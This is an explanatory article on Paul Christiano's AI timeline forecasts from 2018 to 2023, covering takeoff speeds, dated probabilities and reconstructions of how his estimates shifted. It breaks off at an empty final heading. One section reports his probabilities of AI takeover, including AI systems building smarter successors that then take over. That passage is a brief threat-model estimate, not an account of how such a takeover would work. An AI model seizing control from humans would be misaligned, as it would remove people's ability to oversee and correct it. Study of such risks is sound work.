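# Paul Christiano's AI timelines from 2018 to 2023

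## What did Christiano forecast in 2018, and about which events?

Paul Christiano is a researcher in AI alignment, the effort to build AI systems that do what people want. He finished a PhD in learning theory in 2017 and went to OpenAI, where he came to run the team working on language model alignment (Filan, 2021). He then founded the Alignment Research Center, which he headed when the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel interviewed him in 2023. In October 2018 he publicly gave two probabilities for how soon AI would make human labor obsolete, and in 2023 he gave new ones for differently defined events.

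An AI timeline is a forecast of when AI will reach a stated level of capability or effect. It is most useful when it gives a probability for a named event by a specific date. If the event is vague, two people who both predict "powerful AI by 2035" may mean events that are years apart. In Christiano's 2018 picture, for example, AI might outdo people at scientific research well before it could do every job. The date can also be unclear, because forecasters often give a horizon probability, the chance of an event within a fixed number of years from the day they speak. "Within 10 years" ends in 2028 for someone speaking in 2018 and in 2033 for someone speaking in 2023.

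Takeoff speed is a separate quantity that measures how fast the world changes once AI starts to have large effects, whenever that happens. Someone could expect very little until 2060 and then a week of upheaval, or large effects from 2025 followed by fifteen years of steady change. According to the AI safety textbook from CeSIA, a French research center, takeoff speed affects how developers can deal with flaws in their models. Developers who find a flaw in today's language models can patch it in the next version. They could keep working that way in a slow takeoff, but in a fast one they might have to find every such flaw before release.

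### The numbers in the October 2018 interview

80,000 Hours (2018), an organization that advises people on high-impact careers, released a podcast interview with Christiano in October 2018. When the host, Robert Wiblin, asked for his best guess about timelines, Christiano said there was around a 15% chance that human labor would be obsolete within 10 years and around a 35% chance within 20. Counted from the release, those periods end in October 2028 and October 2038.

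Human labor is obsolete when machines do essentially all economically useful work better or more cheaply than people. Christiano did not define the phrase, but a later answer about how people might protect their savings makes its meaning fairly clear. He said that roughly two thirds of GDP went to people as income at the time, and that once human labor was obsolete that share would fall to about zero, with everything going to the owners of capital. An economy in which AI writes most of the software, or in which a fifth of office workers have lost their jobs to it, falls far short of that.

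Christiano said he normally thought about the probability of AI within 10 years and within 20, because those probabilities seemed the most relevant to decisions. Many forecasters asked for a best guess would instead give a median, the year by which they think the event is as likely as not. Another part of the interview shows that he had in mind decisions about what to research. If AI is 50 years away, other people will have plenty of time to rediscover whatever an alignment researcher works out today; he guessed that a one-year lead would shrink to 11 months after five years and to eight months after ten. If AI is 10 years away, hardly anyone will have prepared, and early work matters a great deal. The chance of early arrival is therefore more important than the median when choosing what to research.

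His two figures still imply a median later than 2038, since he gave only a 35% probability to the first 20 years. They also imply that if human labor was not obsolete by 2028, the chance of its becoming so in the following 10 years was 20 in 85, or about 24%. He thought this somewhat more likely to happen in the second decade than in the first.

Christiano thought people could make an irreversible mistake one to two years before human labor became obsolete, during a period of perhaps a few years when the world would already be changing wildly. The probability of reaching that dangerous period by October 2028 is therefore a little above 15%, because it includes the cases where human labor becomes obsolete in 2029 or 2030. If the second decade's 20 percentage points are spread evenly, those cases add two to four points.

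Christiano had these numbers ready because people had asked him before, but he still felt very uncertain about them. He thought they were quite likely to change over the coming year, partly because of new evidence and partly because he would keep thinking about the question. The arguments of people with much higher or much lower numbers struck him as shaky, and he doubted that people more confident than he was had done analysis he should defer to. He didn't think he had done analysis that others should defer to either. These reservations, and the fact that the 2018 figures were round numbers, matter when interpreting a later shift of five points.

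Christiano called his view "incredibly aggressive, incredibly soon" compared with that of the world at large. He thought financial markets had not priced in AI being a huge thing over the next 10 or 20 years, and suggested that someone who found this likely might bet against them by buying shares in technology and semiconductor companies. If 15% and 35% were right, he said, AI was "absurdly neglected," and the large investments then being made in machine learning were a late attempt to catch up with what the odds justified. He put himself in the middle of the small community that thinks about the question a great deal, and perhaps also in the middle of the people whose thinking he most respected.

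### Animal brains as a measuring stick

Christiano gave no model that produces his 15% and 35% figures, but he did explain how he thought about the distance left to cover. He thought most people judged AI by listing the things humans could do that it could not, and that such a list would look discouragingly long until the very end. He preferred to ask what evolution had achieved with different amounts of computation. He ranked animals from insects to small fish, lizards, rats, crows, primates and finally humans, with each step representing roughly ten times more computing power. He placed the AI of 2018 somewhere in the range of insects, and said he was very uncertain about that too.

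Christiano also suggested, based on the record of information technology in general, that the cost of a given level of AI might halve every six to twelve months. The six steps up the ladder from insect to human scale make a factor of a million, or about 20 halvings, so falling costs alone would take AI that far in 10 years at the faster rate and 20 at the slower. Christiano did not do this calculation in the interview, and he called the ladder useful but "not that accurate." Still, the result is close to the 10 or 20 years in the models he said one should take seriously, in which computers reach the scale of the human brain. It also shows why someone reasoning this way would consider both timescales real possibilities.

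AI might not need as much computing power as the human brain to bring about radical change. A program that uses far less computation than an insect's brain can beat any human at chess, which once seemed to require all of a person's intelligence. Christiano argued that science makes better use of the human brain than chess does, but nobody knew how much better. An AI with the computing power of a crow, designed for research from the start, might conceivably outcompete human scientists. He guessed that radical change would begin at least one order of magnitude below the human brain, and found two or three orders plausible. At his rates of cost decline, each order of magnitude shortens the wait by roughly two to three years.

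Christiano also considered whether the field might stall. Wiblin raised a widely shared blog post that predicted an "AI winter," a period in which results disappoint and investors withdraw. Christiano thought the post's arguments were careless and said he would happily bet against the world it described. Even so, he put the chance that the current enthusiasm would keep growing until someone built human-level AI at somewhat less than 50%. He could imagine robotics producing applications worth hundreds of billions or even trillions of dollars, and progress then stalling long before the human level. The estimate of less than 50% has no date, so it cannot be combined with the 15% and the 35%. But it probably helps explain why he gave only about a one-in-three chance for 20 years, even though his way of thinking made 20 years look like enough time.

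Wiblin also asked what might serve as a fire alarm, an event that would give several years' notice. Christiano suggested AI at the level of a lizard or a mouse, meaning a learning algorithm that copes about as well as a mouse across the range of environments mice evolved to handle. He saw two problems with this test. It is hard to reproduce such a wide range in a laboratory, so people would keep disagreeing about whether AI had passed. And because he expected large effects well before human-level AI, a mouse-level system might come too late to give much warning; he wondered whether researchers should already be seriously studying the comparison with insects. He expected the early effects to be largely physical, with robots that had an animal's motor control taking over work in manufacturing, logistics and construction, which he estimated at between 10% and 25% of the American economy.

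### "Takeoff speeds" and the date it lacks

Eight months before the interview came out, Christiano had also argued in a blog post, *Takeoff speeds* (2018), that AI would transform the economy over several years before anyone built human-level AI. He called this slow takeoff and proposed testing it by whether world output doubles over a complete four-year interval before the first one-year interval in which it doubles. An eight-year doubling should likewise come before a two-year one.

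The word "complete" is essential because any year in which output doubles also lies inside a four-year stretch in which output doubles. If the four-year doubling didn't have to finish first, every growing economy would pass the test. At about 3% growth a year, world output takes about 23 years to double. Doubling in four years requires about 19% a year, and doubling in one requires 100%. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), which quotes the test, gives a toy example in which automated factories can copy themselves in two years and three quarters of them are always busy doing so. Their number then doubles about every two and a half years. A world economy that settled into doubling at that rate before growing any faster would count as a slow takeoff.

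The label "slow" is therefore misleading to new readers. AI Impacts compares Christiano's definitions with those of the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who used "slow" for a takeoff lasting decades or centuries, "moderate" for months or years, and "fast" for minutes to days. By duration alone, Christiano's slow takeoff counts as moderate on Bostrom's scale. In the interview, Christiano said he still meant something very fast by most people's standards, with perhaps two years between AI having a very significant economic impact and AI "literally doing everything." The two also timed different things, since Bostrom timed the growth of AI's abilities and Christiano timed its effect on output. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) points out that abilities can grow rapidly without a matching effect on output if laboratories do not deploy their gains.

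Christiano's main argument was that somebody will build a slightly worse version of any very powerful AI first, because worse versions are easier to build, and that this version would affect the world almost as much. He thought history fit this pattern, with nuclear weapons as the biggest exception. The objection he took most seriously was that chimpanzees have brains much like ours but have built nothing, which suggests that abilities can jump near the human level. He replied that evolution had never selected chimpanzees for technological usefulness, whereas companies would select their AI systems for it, and that qualities people deliberately improve tend to improve steadily.

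Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime proponent of fast takeoff, rejected the second premise in a discussion published as Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021). He argued that a precursor may contain 95% of the technology and have far less than 10% of the impact, because the last piece may be the one that lets a system work across many domains at once. He also expected regulation and habit to keep weaker AI from showing up in world output, which would stay on trend until the end. That is a difficulty for a test that relies on GDP. Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* reports that Christiano still allowed about a one-third chance of a fast takeoff. In a later comment on the post *a slow takeoff might still look fast*, Christiano recalled giving it 30% when he wrote "Takeoff speeds," and raised that to between 40% and 50%, nearly all of it in cases close to his test's boundary.

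None of these probabilities concerns a date, and "Takeoff speeds" gives no year or range of years for human-level AI or for either doubling. Its test depends only on the order of events, so it could be met in the 2020s or the 2090s. The post is therefore not an estimate of Christiano's timelines, and a change in his view of takeoff does not by itself mean that his timelines have changed.

Christiano wrote in the post that if takeoff is slow, the effects of AI will be bigger and will come earlier. He meant that if superintelligence arrives in a given year, a gradual approach brings large effects earlier than a sudden one would. Yudkowsky objected that the year is not given. He said people who expect a slow takeoff usually expect superintelligence later as well, so the large effects they predict are also further from the present. Both men could be right, since Christiano was counting back from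 superintelligence and Yudkowsky was counting forward from 2021. Neither claim yields a calendar year without a date for superintelligence, which the post does not give.

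## What probabilities did Christiano give between 2019 and 2023, and in what form?

Apart from the 2018 figures, Christiano's best-known probabilities date from 2023. Two of his numbers from the years in between concern related questions. Astral Codex Ten attributed to him a one-third chance of a fast takeoff, and in 2021 he made a forecast about AI at the International Mathematical Olympiad. In October 2023 he gave a 40% chance of a certain kind of AI by 2040, but then said the number was probably older than ChatGPT. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, so the forecast may date from that year.

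The table lists his main probabilities from 2023 in date order. The April figures are chances of things going badly once AI is powerful, and they include no forecast of when AI will become powerful.

| When | Event | Probability | Reservation |
|---|---|---|---|
| April | "Doom" shortly after AI reaches the human level | about 50% | "Maybe"; no calendar date |
| April | AI takeover with many or most humans dead | 10–20% | No calendar date |
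| April | Humanity irreversibly messes up its future within 10 years of building powerful AI | 46% | Precise to half a significant figure |
| Mid-2023 | Human-level self-driving cars within 10 years | maybe 80% | He had not thought about it hard |
| July | Transformative AI by July 2033 | roughly 30% | The AGI researchers he most respects tend to think this too low |
| October | AI able to build a Dyson sphere by 2030 | 15% | Cached number, months old |
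| October | AI able to build a Dyson sphere by 2040 | 40% | Cached number, probably older than ChatGPT |
| October | AI with "basically the smarts" for human jobs within about three years | 50% | "Pretty big error bars" |

### The chances of disaster he gave in April

Bankless' *How to Solve AI Alignment with Paul Christiano* (2023), a two-hour podcast episode, has an eight-minute chapter called "Timing," but the numbers reported in the news were probabilities of disaster. Bove (2023) quoted two of them in *OpenAI's former top safety researcher says there's a '10 to 20% chance'*. Christiano put the chance of an AI takeover that leaves many or most humans dead at 10% to 20%, and the chance of doom "shortly after" AI systems reach human level at maybe 50-50.

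The second number is much larger because it covers more than takeover. Christiano imagined about a year passing between AI first becoming very important and change starting to speed up, in a passage that appears in The Independent's *ChatGPT creator says there’s 50% chance AI ends in ‘doom’*. On that view, he said, many troubles may feel like AI problems because they happen very soon after people build AI. A war fought with newly invented weapons, for example, could count toward the 50% even if every AI system obeyed its owners. The one-year transition is an estimate of takeoff speed. Christiano described his own view of that speed as a little less extreme than Yudkowsky's, according to TechRadar's *Will AI spell doom for humanity?*

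Journalists added timing that was not in the remarks they quoted. Bove wrote that Christiano saw a decent chance of calamity "in the near future," while TechRadar described the 10% to 20% chance of takeover as something that might happen "eventually." The Independent's headline also left out the condition that AI must first reach human level, which made a conditional estimate into a flat prediction. Bankless similarly presented the lower figure as a flat prediction. Hoffman's *Why you need to listen to our conversation with Paul Christiano* told subscribers there was a 10% to 20% chance of a catastrophic outcome for humanity, without giving a date.

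Christiano published a fuller list later that month, in a post about his views on "doom." He wrote it largely because people had misinterpreted numbers he had quoted on a podcast. His headline figure was a 46% chance that humanity irreversibly messes up its future within 10 years of building powerful AI. He reached it by adding three probabilities:

- 22% for an AI takeover.
- 9% for most humans dying in some other way, such as a more destructive war or terrorism, either as a direct consequence of AI or during the rapid change soon after it.
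- 15% for ruining the future by other means during that change, such as creating a permanent dystopia or making unwise commitments.

The takeover figure has two parts, which *Graphical representations of Paul Christiano's doom model* sets out in flow diagrams. Christiano gave a 15% chance that humans build AI systems that take over, and a 7% chance that the systems humans build behave but then build smarter successors that take over later. He separately gave a 20% chance that most humans die within 10 years of powerful AI, with 11 percentage points from takeover and nine from other causes. These figures assume that people do their best to prevent disaster. If nobody tried to avoid takeover, he thought the 15% would be more like 50%.

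The post defines powerful AI as AI "powerful enough to make human labor obsolete," the same event he had forecast in 2018. But the 10-year period now starts when that event happens, rather than on the date of the forecast. If it happened in 2045, the period would end in 2055. Two people who expected powerful AI in 2030 and 2090 respectively could therefore agree with every number on the list.

To get a dated risk from the post, one has to multiply its probabilities by a timeline. In July, Christiano gave roughly a 30% chance of transformative AI by July 2033. If transformative AI and powerful AI are treated as the same event, there is about a 14% chance (30% of 46%) that humanity builds powerful AI by July 2033 and irreversibly messes up its future within 10 years of building it. This assumes that AI is equally dangerous whenever it arrives, which Christiano probably wouldn't accept, since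 he had argued in 2018 that hardly anyone will have prepared if AI comes early.

He also warned readers not to take the figures too seriously, writing that they had "0.5 significant figures" and that he might say 50% one day, 66% the next and 33% the day after, usually without any new evidence. Only the 15% figure had much to do with his day job, and he didn't recommend deferring even to that figure. If his estimates of dates varied as much from day to day, a change of 5 or 10 percentage points between two interviews could be noise.

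### Declining to forecast AGI by 2043

In mid-2023, Christiano commented at length on an essay arguing that transformative artificial general intelligence (AGI) by 2043 was less than 1% likely. To meet the essay's demanding standard, AI had to be able to do nearly all human work for no more than it costs to employ people. The essay reached a figure of 0.4% by multiplying the probabilities of a series of steps, including 60% for finding the necessary algorithms and 16% for making the systems cheap enough to run.

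When the authors asked Christiano for his own probabilities within their framework, he declined because he didn't know what the events referred to well enough to put numbers on them. For instance, one step concerned cheap, capable robots, but how good the robots had to be depended entirely on how good the AI was. A powerful enough AI could manage with existing robot bodies, while a weak one would need wildly superhuman bodies.

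His deeper objection was to multiplying the probabilities. Better algorithms can make up for expensive computers, and cheaper computers can make up for poor algorithms, so AGI doesn't require every factor to turn out well. He compared the method to estimating the chance that the sum of five normally distributed quantities exceeds its mean by requiring each quantity to exceed its own mean. That gives one in 32, when the correct answer is one half. The authors replied that each of their probabilities assumed success at the earlier steps. Christiano thought this didn't help, because a war or a shortage of chips would make AGI harder to build but not impossible, and so should be added to the other difficulties.

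The one dated probability he gave in the exchange was about self-driving cars. He thought the chance of human-level self-driving within 10 years was well above 50%, "maybe" 80%, though he hadn't thought about it hard. By human-level he meant roughly as safe, at a given speed, as a tourist driving in a random American city. He added that explosive technological change driven by AI was "reasonably likely" to come first. That remark bears on his AI timelines, but he put no number on it, and the 80% applies only to self-driving.

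Christiano also said that he didn't often think about AGI timelines, especially under such an extreme definition. He preferred to think about transformative AI, which he described as AI with as much economic impact as a simulated human available at some price. One reason was that he expected AI to automate research and development, which would bring AGI much sooner. He said he would have made broadly the same arguments if the organizers of the essay contest had asked when electricity production would grow 100,000-fold. He expected many extreme milestones to follow within a fairly short time once AI was speeding up technology in general.

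### Transformative AI by July 2033

In a July 2023 post about bets he had lost on self-driving cars, Christiano gave roughly a 30% chance of transformative AI, the event he preferred to forecast, by July 2033. He defined it as systems "as economically impactful as a low-cost simulations of arbitrary human experts," which he thought would be enough to end life as we know it one way or another. His 15% estimate from 2018 also covered the next 10 years, but it was for a differently defined event.

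Transformative AI has to affect the economy as much as if any company could cheaply rent a working simulation of any engineer, chemist or lawyer. A commenter objected that AI could transform the world without matching human experts, and Christiano agreed. He had set the threshold by economic impact, and expected the systems that crossed it to be weaker than experts in some respects and stronger, faster or cheaper in others. An AI that performed badly in a courtroom could still qualify if it did enough research and engineering at low cost. This makes the forecast easier to satisfy than one about AI that can do everything an expert can, but harder to check, since nobody can observe the economy that simulated experts would have produced.

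With hindsight, Christiano thought he should have given a probability of about 30% to self-driving taxis in 10 American cities by July 2023, and he now gave about the same to transformative AI over the next 10 years. He rounded the AI figure to fit this analogy, but he had spent thousands of hours thinking about AI and hundreds on forecasting, compared with 10 to 20 hours learning about self-driving cars and an hour or two on that forecast.

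Expert opinion also differed between the two cases. People working on self-driving cars had tended to think 30% was too high, whereas the AGI researchers Christiano most respected, who he believed had the best records over the previous decade, tended to think 30% by July 2033 was too low. He thought the wider machine learning community, public intellectuals and investors held similar views in the two cases. He wrote that seeing things take surprisingly long had tempered his timelines, but not enough to bring him below 30% for "truly crazy stuff" within 10 years. His estimate was between those of the specialists he trusted and the more skeptical people around them, roughly where he had placed himself in 2018.

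### The Dyson-sphere forecast and the age of its numbers

In October 2023, Patel asked in *Paul Christiano — Preventing an AI takeover* when there would be an AI capable of building a Dyson sphere, a structure around a star that captures most of its energy. Christiano found the phrasing slightly odd, because building one depends on a civilization's physical infrastructure as well as its AI. He took a Dyson sphere to mean something like a billion times the energy in all the sunlight that reaches Earth. He gave "maybe" a 15% chance by 2030 and a 40% chance by 2040.

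Exactly what Christiano was forecasting is somewhat unclear. Patel asked about an AI with a certain ability, but Christiano went on to talk about industrial growth by a factor of a billion, which suggests an economy well on its way to building the thing. The deadline is clearer, because Christiano said that six years and three months was not a lot of time. Counted from early October 2023, that period ends at the beginning of January 2030, so "by 2030" seems to mean before 2030 begins.

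He thought AI would probably need to be doing human jobs within about three or four years, by 2026 or 2027, to reach the Dyson-sphere stage by 2030. He expected that stage to come a couple of years after AI's wages were high relative to human wages, and weeks or months after AI could do literally all human cognitive labor. A 15% chance of the Dyson-sphere stage by 2030 thus implies a higher chance of AI doing most human jobs by then.

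His July and October forecasts fit together fairly well once that gap is taken into account. He had given a 30% chance of transformative AI by July 2033. A straight line between his Dyson-sphere forecasts, 15% at the start of 2030 and 40% at the start of 2040, gives 24% for the same month. But if transformative AI comes two years before the Dyson-sphere stage, the right comparison is with July 2035, when the line is at 29%. The numbers are too round for the close match to mean much, and he may not have had exactly a two-year gap in mind. Still, there is no sign here that the two forecasts came from different views of when AI would arrive.

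Christiano immediately described the 15% and 40% as cached numbers, meaning that he was repeating old estimates without working them out again. He said they were six or nine months old, which would date them to between January and April 2023. Later in the interview he said the 40% was probably from before the release of ChatGPT, or before he had seen GPT-3.5 or GPT-4, two of the OpenAI language models behind it. These dates do not quite agree, because ChatGPT came out in November 2022, more than 10 months before the interview. An estimate from January or February 2023 would be six to nine months old and would predate GPT-4's release in March 2023, but it would not predate ChatGPT.

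The wording doesn't establish when Christiano formed the estimate, because the sentence about the age of the 40% is garbled in the machine-made transcript Patel published. The transcript has other errors too, such as "cash" for "cached" and, once, "decimal sphere" for "Dyson sphere." The safest conclusion is that Christiano formed the estimate between late 2022 and early 2023, or possibly earlier. He applied the first dating to both numbers and the second only to the 40%, so it is unclear whether the 15% is as old.

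When Patel then pressed him on the near term, Christiano gave a 50-50 chance that AI would have "basically the smarts" to do human jobs within three years. He then considered a system with about 100,000 times the effective training compute of GPT-4, which is the computation used in training, adjusted upward for better algorithms. He gave a chance of between a half and two thirds, settling on a half, that such a system would still need a great deal of deployment work before it could do many jobs. He called this work "schlep," meaning gathering data, fine-tuning the model and changing how people work.

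If AI has a 50% chance of being smart enough and, if it is, a 50% chance of not needing much deployment work, the combined probability is 25%. Christiano wanted to subtract something for possible slowdowns, whether deliberate or because companies are bad at deploying AI, and for the chance that nobody builds models that large in three or four years. These would have to reduce the 25% by two fifths to reach his 15%, though he didn't do that calculation himself. He called all the numbers "pretty made up" and noted that the new ones implied a probability by 2040 closer to 60% than to his earlier 40%.

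Patel's summary of the episode says it covers why Christiano has "relatively modest timelines (40% by 2040, 15% by 2030)." The summary doesn't mention the Dyson sphere or the age of the estimates, so a reader could easily mistake the numbers for new forecasts of human-level AI. "Modest" is also questionable, because Christiano gave even odds that AI would be smart enough within three years. He said he had more sympathy for people who wondered how it could fail to happen in three years than for people who were sure it wouldn't happen in eight.

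## How far did language models move the numbers?

In 2018 Christiano gave a 15% chance that human labor would be obsolete within 10 years, and in July 2023 he gave a 30% chance of transformative AI within 10 years. The doubling overstates how much he changed his mind, because the 2023 forecast covers a period that starts almost five years later. In 2018 he already thought the change was somewhat more likely to come in the second decade than in the first, so he would have given a higher number in 2023 even if his view had stayed the same.

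### Rolling the 2018 forecast forward

Christiano didn't work out what his 2018 numbers implied for 2023, so the figures here are a reconstruction. They assume, for simplicity, that the chance of human labor becoming obsolete is the same in every year of a given decade. A 15% chance over the first decade is then about 1.6% a year, and reaching 35% by October 2038 requires about 2.6% a year over the second decade.

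By July 2023 almost five years had passed without the event, so the roughly 7% chance assigned to those years no longer counts. The next 10 years contain five and a quarter years at the lower rate and four and three quarters at the higher one. The chance that the event doesn't happen is 0.918 for the first period and 0.880 for the second. Multiplying these gives 0.808, which leaves a 19% chance of the event by July 2033. The moving window therefore explains about four points of the 15-point rise from 15% to 30% and leaves about 11 unexplained.

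The result depends on the shape of the curve, since the 2018 numbers fix it at only two dates. If the yearly chance climbs smoothly through both dates, the result is 20%, which is hardly different. But Christiano may have thought that almost nothing would happen in the first few years. In 80,000 Hours' *Paul Christiano on how OpenAI is developing real solutions*, he suggested that people with very short timelines might also give probabilities for less than 10 years, and he gave none himself. If his whole 15% fell after July 2023, the old view implies about 25% by July 2033, which leaves only five points of the rise to explain. To reach 30% without any change of view, about three quarters of the second decade's probability would also have to fall in its first half.

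The two forecasts also concern different events. Transformative AI, as Christiano defined it, could arrive while people still do plenty of useful work, so it probably comes before human labor is obsolete. If it comes two years before, the right comparison is the old curve's 21% for July 2025 to July 2035. A longer gap wouldn't raise that figure much, because the old curve gives at most about 24% to any 10-year period ending by October 2038.

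The Dyson-sphere forecast needs the opposite adjustment, because Christiano expected that stage to come between a few weeks and a couple of years after AI took over human work. The table gives the old curve's values for no gap and for a two-year gap, taking "by 2030" and "by 2040" to mean by the start of those years.

| Forecast in 2023 | 2018 curve, no gap between events | 2018 curve, two-year gap | What Christiano said |
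|---|---|---|---|
| Transformative AI by July 2033 | 19% | 21% | 30% |
| Dyson-sphere stage by 2030 | 11% | 7% | 15% |
| Dyson-sphere stage by 2040 | 32% | 28% | 40% |

The 2040 row depends on the assumption that the second decade's yearly rate continues for 15 months after October 2038, to January 2040. Counting to the end of 2030 and 2040 instead would raise the no-gap figures to 13% and 34%.

All three stated numbers are higher than the old curve, but the Dyson-sphere pair is weak evidence of a change. If all of Christiano's 15% from 2018 fell after October 2023, the old curve with no gap gives 18% by 2030 and 37% by 2040. His newer 15% for 2030 would then suggest slightly later dates. With the two-year gap, the same curve gives 13% and 34%, so his numbers would still suggest slightly earlier dates. A difference of a few points means little when the numbers are this round. The 30% in July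 is better evidence because it is higher than the old curve under every reasonable shape.

### Whether 40% should have been 60%

These comparisons can't isolate the effect of ChatGPT or GPT-4. Christiano probably formed at least the 40% before he had seen either, so it reflects whatever he had learned from 2018 up to late 2022 or early 2023. When Patel asked what evidence might move him to 20% or 60% by 2040, Christiano said he didn't know whether the 40% still held, or whether he should be at something like 60% after GPT-3.5 and GPT-4.

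The near-term probabilities he improvised in the interview also pointed to about 60%, and he said he had no idea which of the two figures he would endorse on reflection.

The 2018 curve gives 32% by 2040, so 40% would be a rise of eight points and 60% a rise of 28. If 60% was right, most of the shortening since 2018 came from the language models of late 2022 and 2023. Assuming 15% by 2030, the chance of reaching the Dyson-sphere stage during the 2030s, if it hadn't come before, is 29% with the 40% figure and 53% with the 60% figure.

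His July forecast, made four months after GPT-4 came out, doesn't settle which number he believed, because the answer depends on the gap between the two events. With a two-year gap, his 30% matches the path to 40% by 2040, since the path to 60% would put the comparable figure at 40%. But if the events come at nearly the same time, his 30% is closer to the 31% on the path to 60% than to the 24% on the path to 40%. He may not have had a single settled view.

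### Why the near-term number stayed low

Christiano described his 15% by 2030 as a compromise between two views. AI systems already seemed good at many things and were improving so fast that he found it hard to name anything they would be unable to do. On the other hand, the forecast required industrial growth by a factor of about a billion, and there was little proof even in principle that AI could do very useful cognitive work. He also gave a lot of weight to the rule that things take longer than people expect, especially for forecasts over three or four years and less so for those over 10 or 20. He had drawn the same lesson from self-driving cars.

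The first of his two factors of a half was the chance that scaled-up models would be smart enough. Developers can predict a model's training loss, a measure of how badly it guesses the next word of a text, from the amount of computation and data they use. Christiano accepted that loss would keep falling and that models would keep getting smarter, but he thought nobody knew how to tell from a given loss whether a model could do research or hold a job. He thought comparing impressions of successive models was a poor guide too. Someone might notice that GPT-4 seemed a good deal smarter than GPT-3.5 and guess that four more such steps would be enough, but the guess could easily be wrong by several steps.

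Christiano thought economic value might eventually provide a better trend for forecasting. Once AI systems are doing actual jobs, a forecaster can track their progress from one job to the next instead of extrapolating from the impression left by a chat to the automation of all research. But he said that by the time this trend was clear enough to use, the world might be one or two years from "the end of days."

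Patel doubted that economic value would give any warning. He suggested that chimpanzees that gradually became smarter would be worth almost nothing to an employer until they were nearly human, and then worth a great deal. Christiano thought they would produce considerable value well before they reached the human level, if people had thoroughly domesticated them so that they tried their best to be useful employees. But he also suspected that the difference between a chimpanzee and a human was smaller than the difference between GPT-3 and GPT-4. A single new generation of models might therefore cross the whole range in which chimpanzees would gradually become more useful, so he still expected a fairly abrupt change.

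Christiano also had doubts about just making GPT-4 bigger. He argued that predicting text teaches a weak model a great deal, because almost everything in the text is new to it, but that prediction becomes a worse and worse signal for getting smarter as the model improves. He thought there was probably some size at which GPT-4's recipe would more likely than not produce a drop-in replacement for a human worker, but that this size would be very large. In his view, though, engineers always have to change things when they scale a system up by five orders of magnitude, and he was more optimistic about those changes than people who say that AI needs new insights.

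The other half was for deployment work. A drop-in replacement is a system an employer can put into any role a person could fill, with no more preparation than a new hire would need. Christiano thought even a model with 100,000 times GPT-4's effective training compute might fall short of that, because models learn from fine-tuning differently from how people learn on the job or by watching colleagues. His estimate covered two kinds of failure. Models might still be weaker than people in important ways, or they might be capable enough but awkward to fit into existing jobs.

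Christiano multiplied the two halves only to forecast the next few years, and the second half already assumed a model that was "in some sense" smart enough. His calculation therefore differs from the method he had criticized a few months earlier in the essay on AGI by 2043, although the two may look alike. Deployment work takes time, and a five-year delay could make a forecast for 2030 wrong without affecting one for 2040. Patel found the 40% puzzling for the same reason, since it was unclear what would hold AI back until after 2040 if there were even odds of it being smart enough within about four years. Christiano replied mainly that the 40% was old.

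Christiano wanted to allow for slowdowns. He also expected scaling to be much faster over the next four or five years than afterward, so if models weren't good enough by the late 2020s, he couldn't assume that growth at the same rate would make them so.

Better algorithms would make up for part of that. Patel pointed out that deep learning had steadily produced new ideas since 2012, and asked whether another 17 years of them would bring human-level AI even if scaling failed. Christiano expected progress to slow if the number of researchers stayed the same, because they would use up the easy improvements. The recent pace had depended on investment starting small and growing quickly, so that the field doubled in size whenever the problems became twice as hard. He thought it might still grow from hundreds of people searching for improvements to tens of thousands. He expected better algorithms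 to add perhaps three or four orders of magnitude of effective training compute by 2040, though he said he had no private information about recent gains.

### The cost of learning a month-long job

Christiano thought the length of the tasks AI has to learn was the consideration that could most change the outlook. A language model learns by guessing the next word, comparing its guess with the real one and adjusting itself, so every word of text is a separate exercise with an immediate answer. To learn to be a good employee over a month, the model has to pick up how a particular workplace operates and act on that for weeks. It finds out how well it did only at the end, so the whole month provides just one exercise.

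A trillion words of text contain about a trillion examples of next-word prediction, but only a million examples of a month's work if each month leaves a record of a million words. A developer who needs as many examples of long tasks as of short ones therefore needs far more computation. Christiano said that in the worst case the computation required rises in proportion to the length of the task, and he considered that "quite plausible."

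Suppose a model has learned to produce a couple of sentences, which take a person about 10 seconds to say. A working month of 160 hours is about 58,000 times as long. If the training compute needed rose in proportion to task length, teaching the model month-long tasks would use up more than half of the 100,000-fold increase in effective training compute that Christiano had been discussing for the next few years.

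Christiano also gave the main reason to think the estimate was too high. What an employee learns about a workplace helps in predicting what people there will write next, so a language model that can read a very long record is already learning part of the job. But he thought next-word prediction still provided far fewer effective examples of the long task than of the short one.

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, took the opposite view in an August 2023 interview with Patel, *Dario Amodei (Anthropic CEO) — The hidden pattern behind every AI breakthrough*. He agreed that models would need reinforcement learning, in which a system improves by trial and reward, to handle longer tasks, but he didn't expect this to take much extra computation. He thought people who feared otherwise had underestimated how much a model already learns on its own. Neither man offered measurements,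 so the amount of extra computation needed remained uncertain by several orders of magnitude.

### How far behind the brain?

Christiano's most specific argument for short timelines came from comparing machine learning with the brain. In 2018 he ranked AI against animals and placed it near insects. By 2023 the systems were large enough to compare directly with humans, and the question became how efficiently they learned.

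People need much less data than language models do to become expert at something. To estimate how much data a brain takes in, Christiano considered a single synapse, a connection between two nerve cells, which he treated as the counterpart of one adjustable parameter in a model. If a synapse receives about one signal a second, and each signal carries around 10 bits, it receives roughly 10 billion bits over the 630 million seconds in twenty years. Christiano thought language models already trained on more than that. They seem to use less computation than the brain does on each piece of data, but to train on far more data.

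He guessed that the overall gap in efficiency between machines and brains was three or four orders of magnitude. He based this on an earlier comparison of things made by evolution with things made by people, such as leaves with solar panels, muscles with motors, and eyes with cameras. Evolution's versions were typically better by about three orders of magnitude in operating efficiency or performance, and by five or six in the energy needed to manufacture them. Roads and wheels beat legs, but only because animals can't build roads. He admitted that most people would object to his choice of examples, but by his comparison, a machine that learned 1,000 or 10,000 times less efficiently than a brain would be typical of human engineering.

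On that view, Christiano said, human-level learning would take around 10^27 operations of training, "which is not so far." He seems to have started from an earlier estimate of 10^24 that came up in the conversation, which he remembered as mainly a count of the operations a brain performs. Multiplying that by 1,000 gives 10^27, and by 10,000 gives 10^28.

OpenAI hadn't published the figure for GPT-4, but Patel guessed 2 × 10^25. If he was right, 10^27 is only 50 times GPT-4's training computation and 10^28 is 500 times. Both are far below the 100,000-fold increase that Christiano gave even odds of producing a smart enough system. Taken alone, the brain comparison would justify a much higher probability. But it assumes that developers can find a training task that teaches what a human life teaches, and Christiano doubted that predicting text or doing month-long jobs could be that task. He offered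 the estimate as a point in favor of short timelines and didn't turn it into a probability.

### Patel's objection from Amodei's view of scaling

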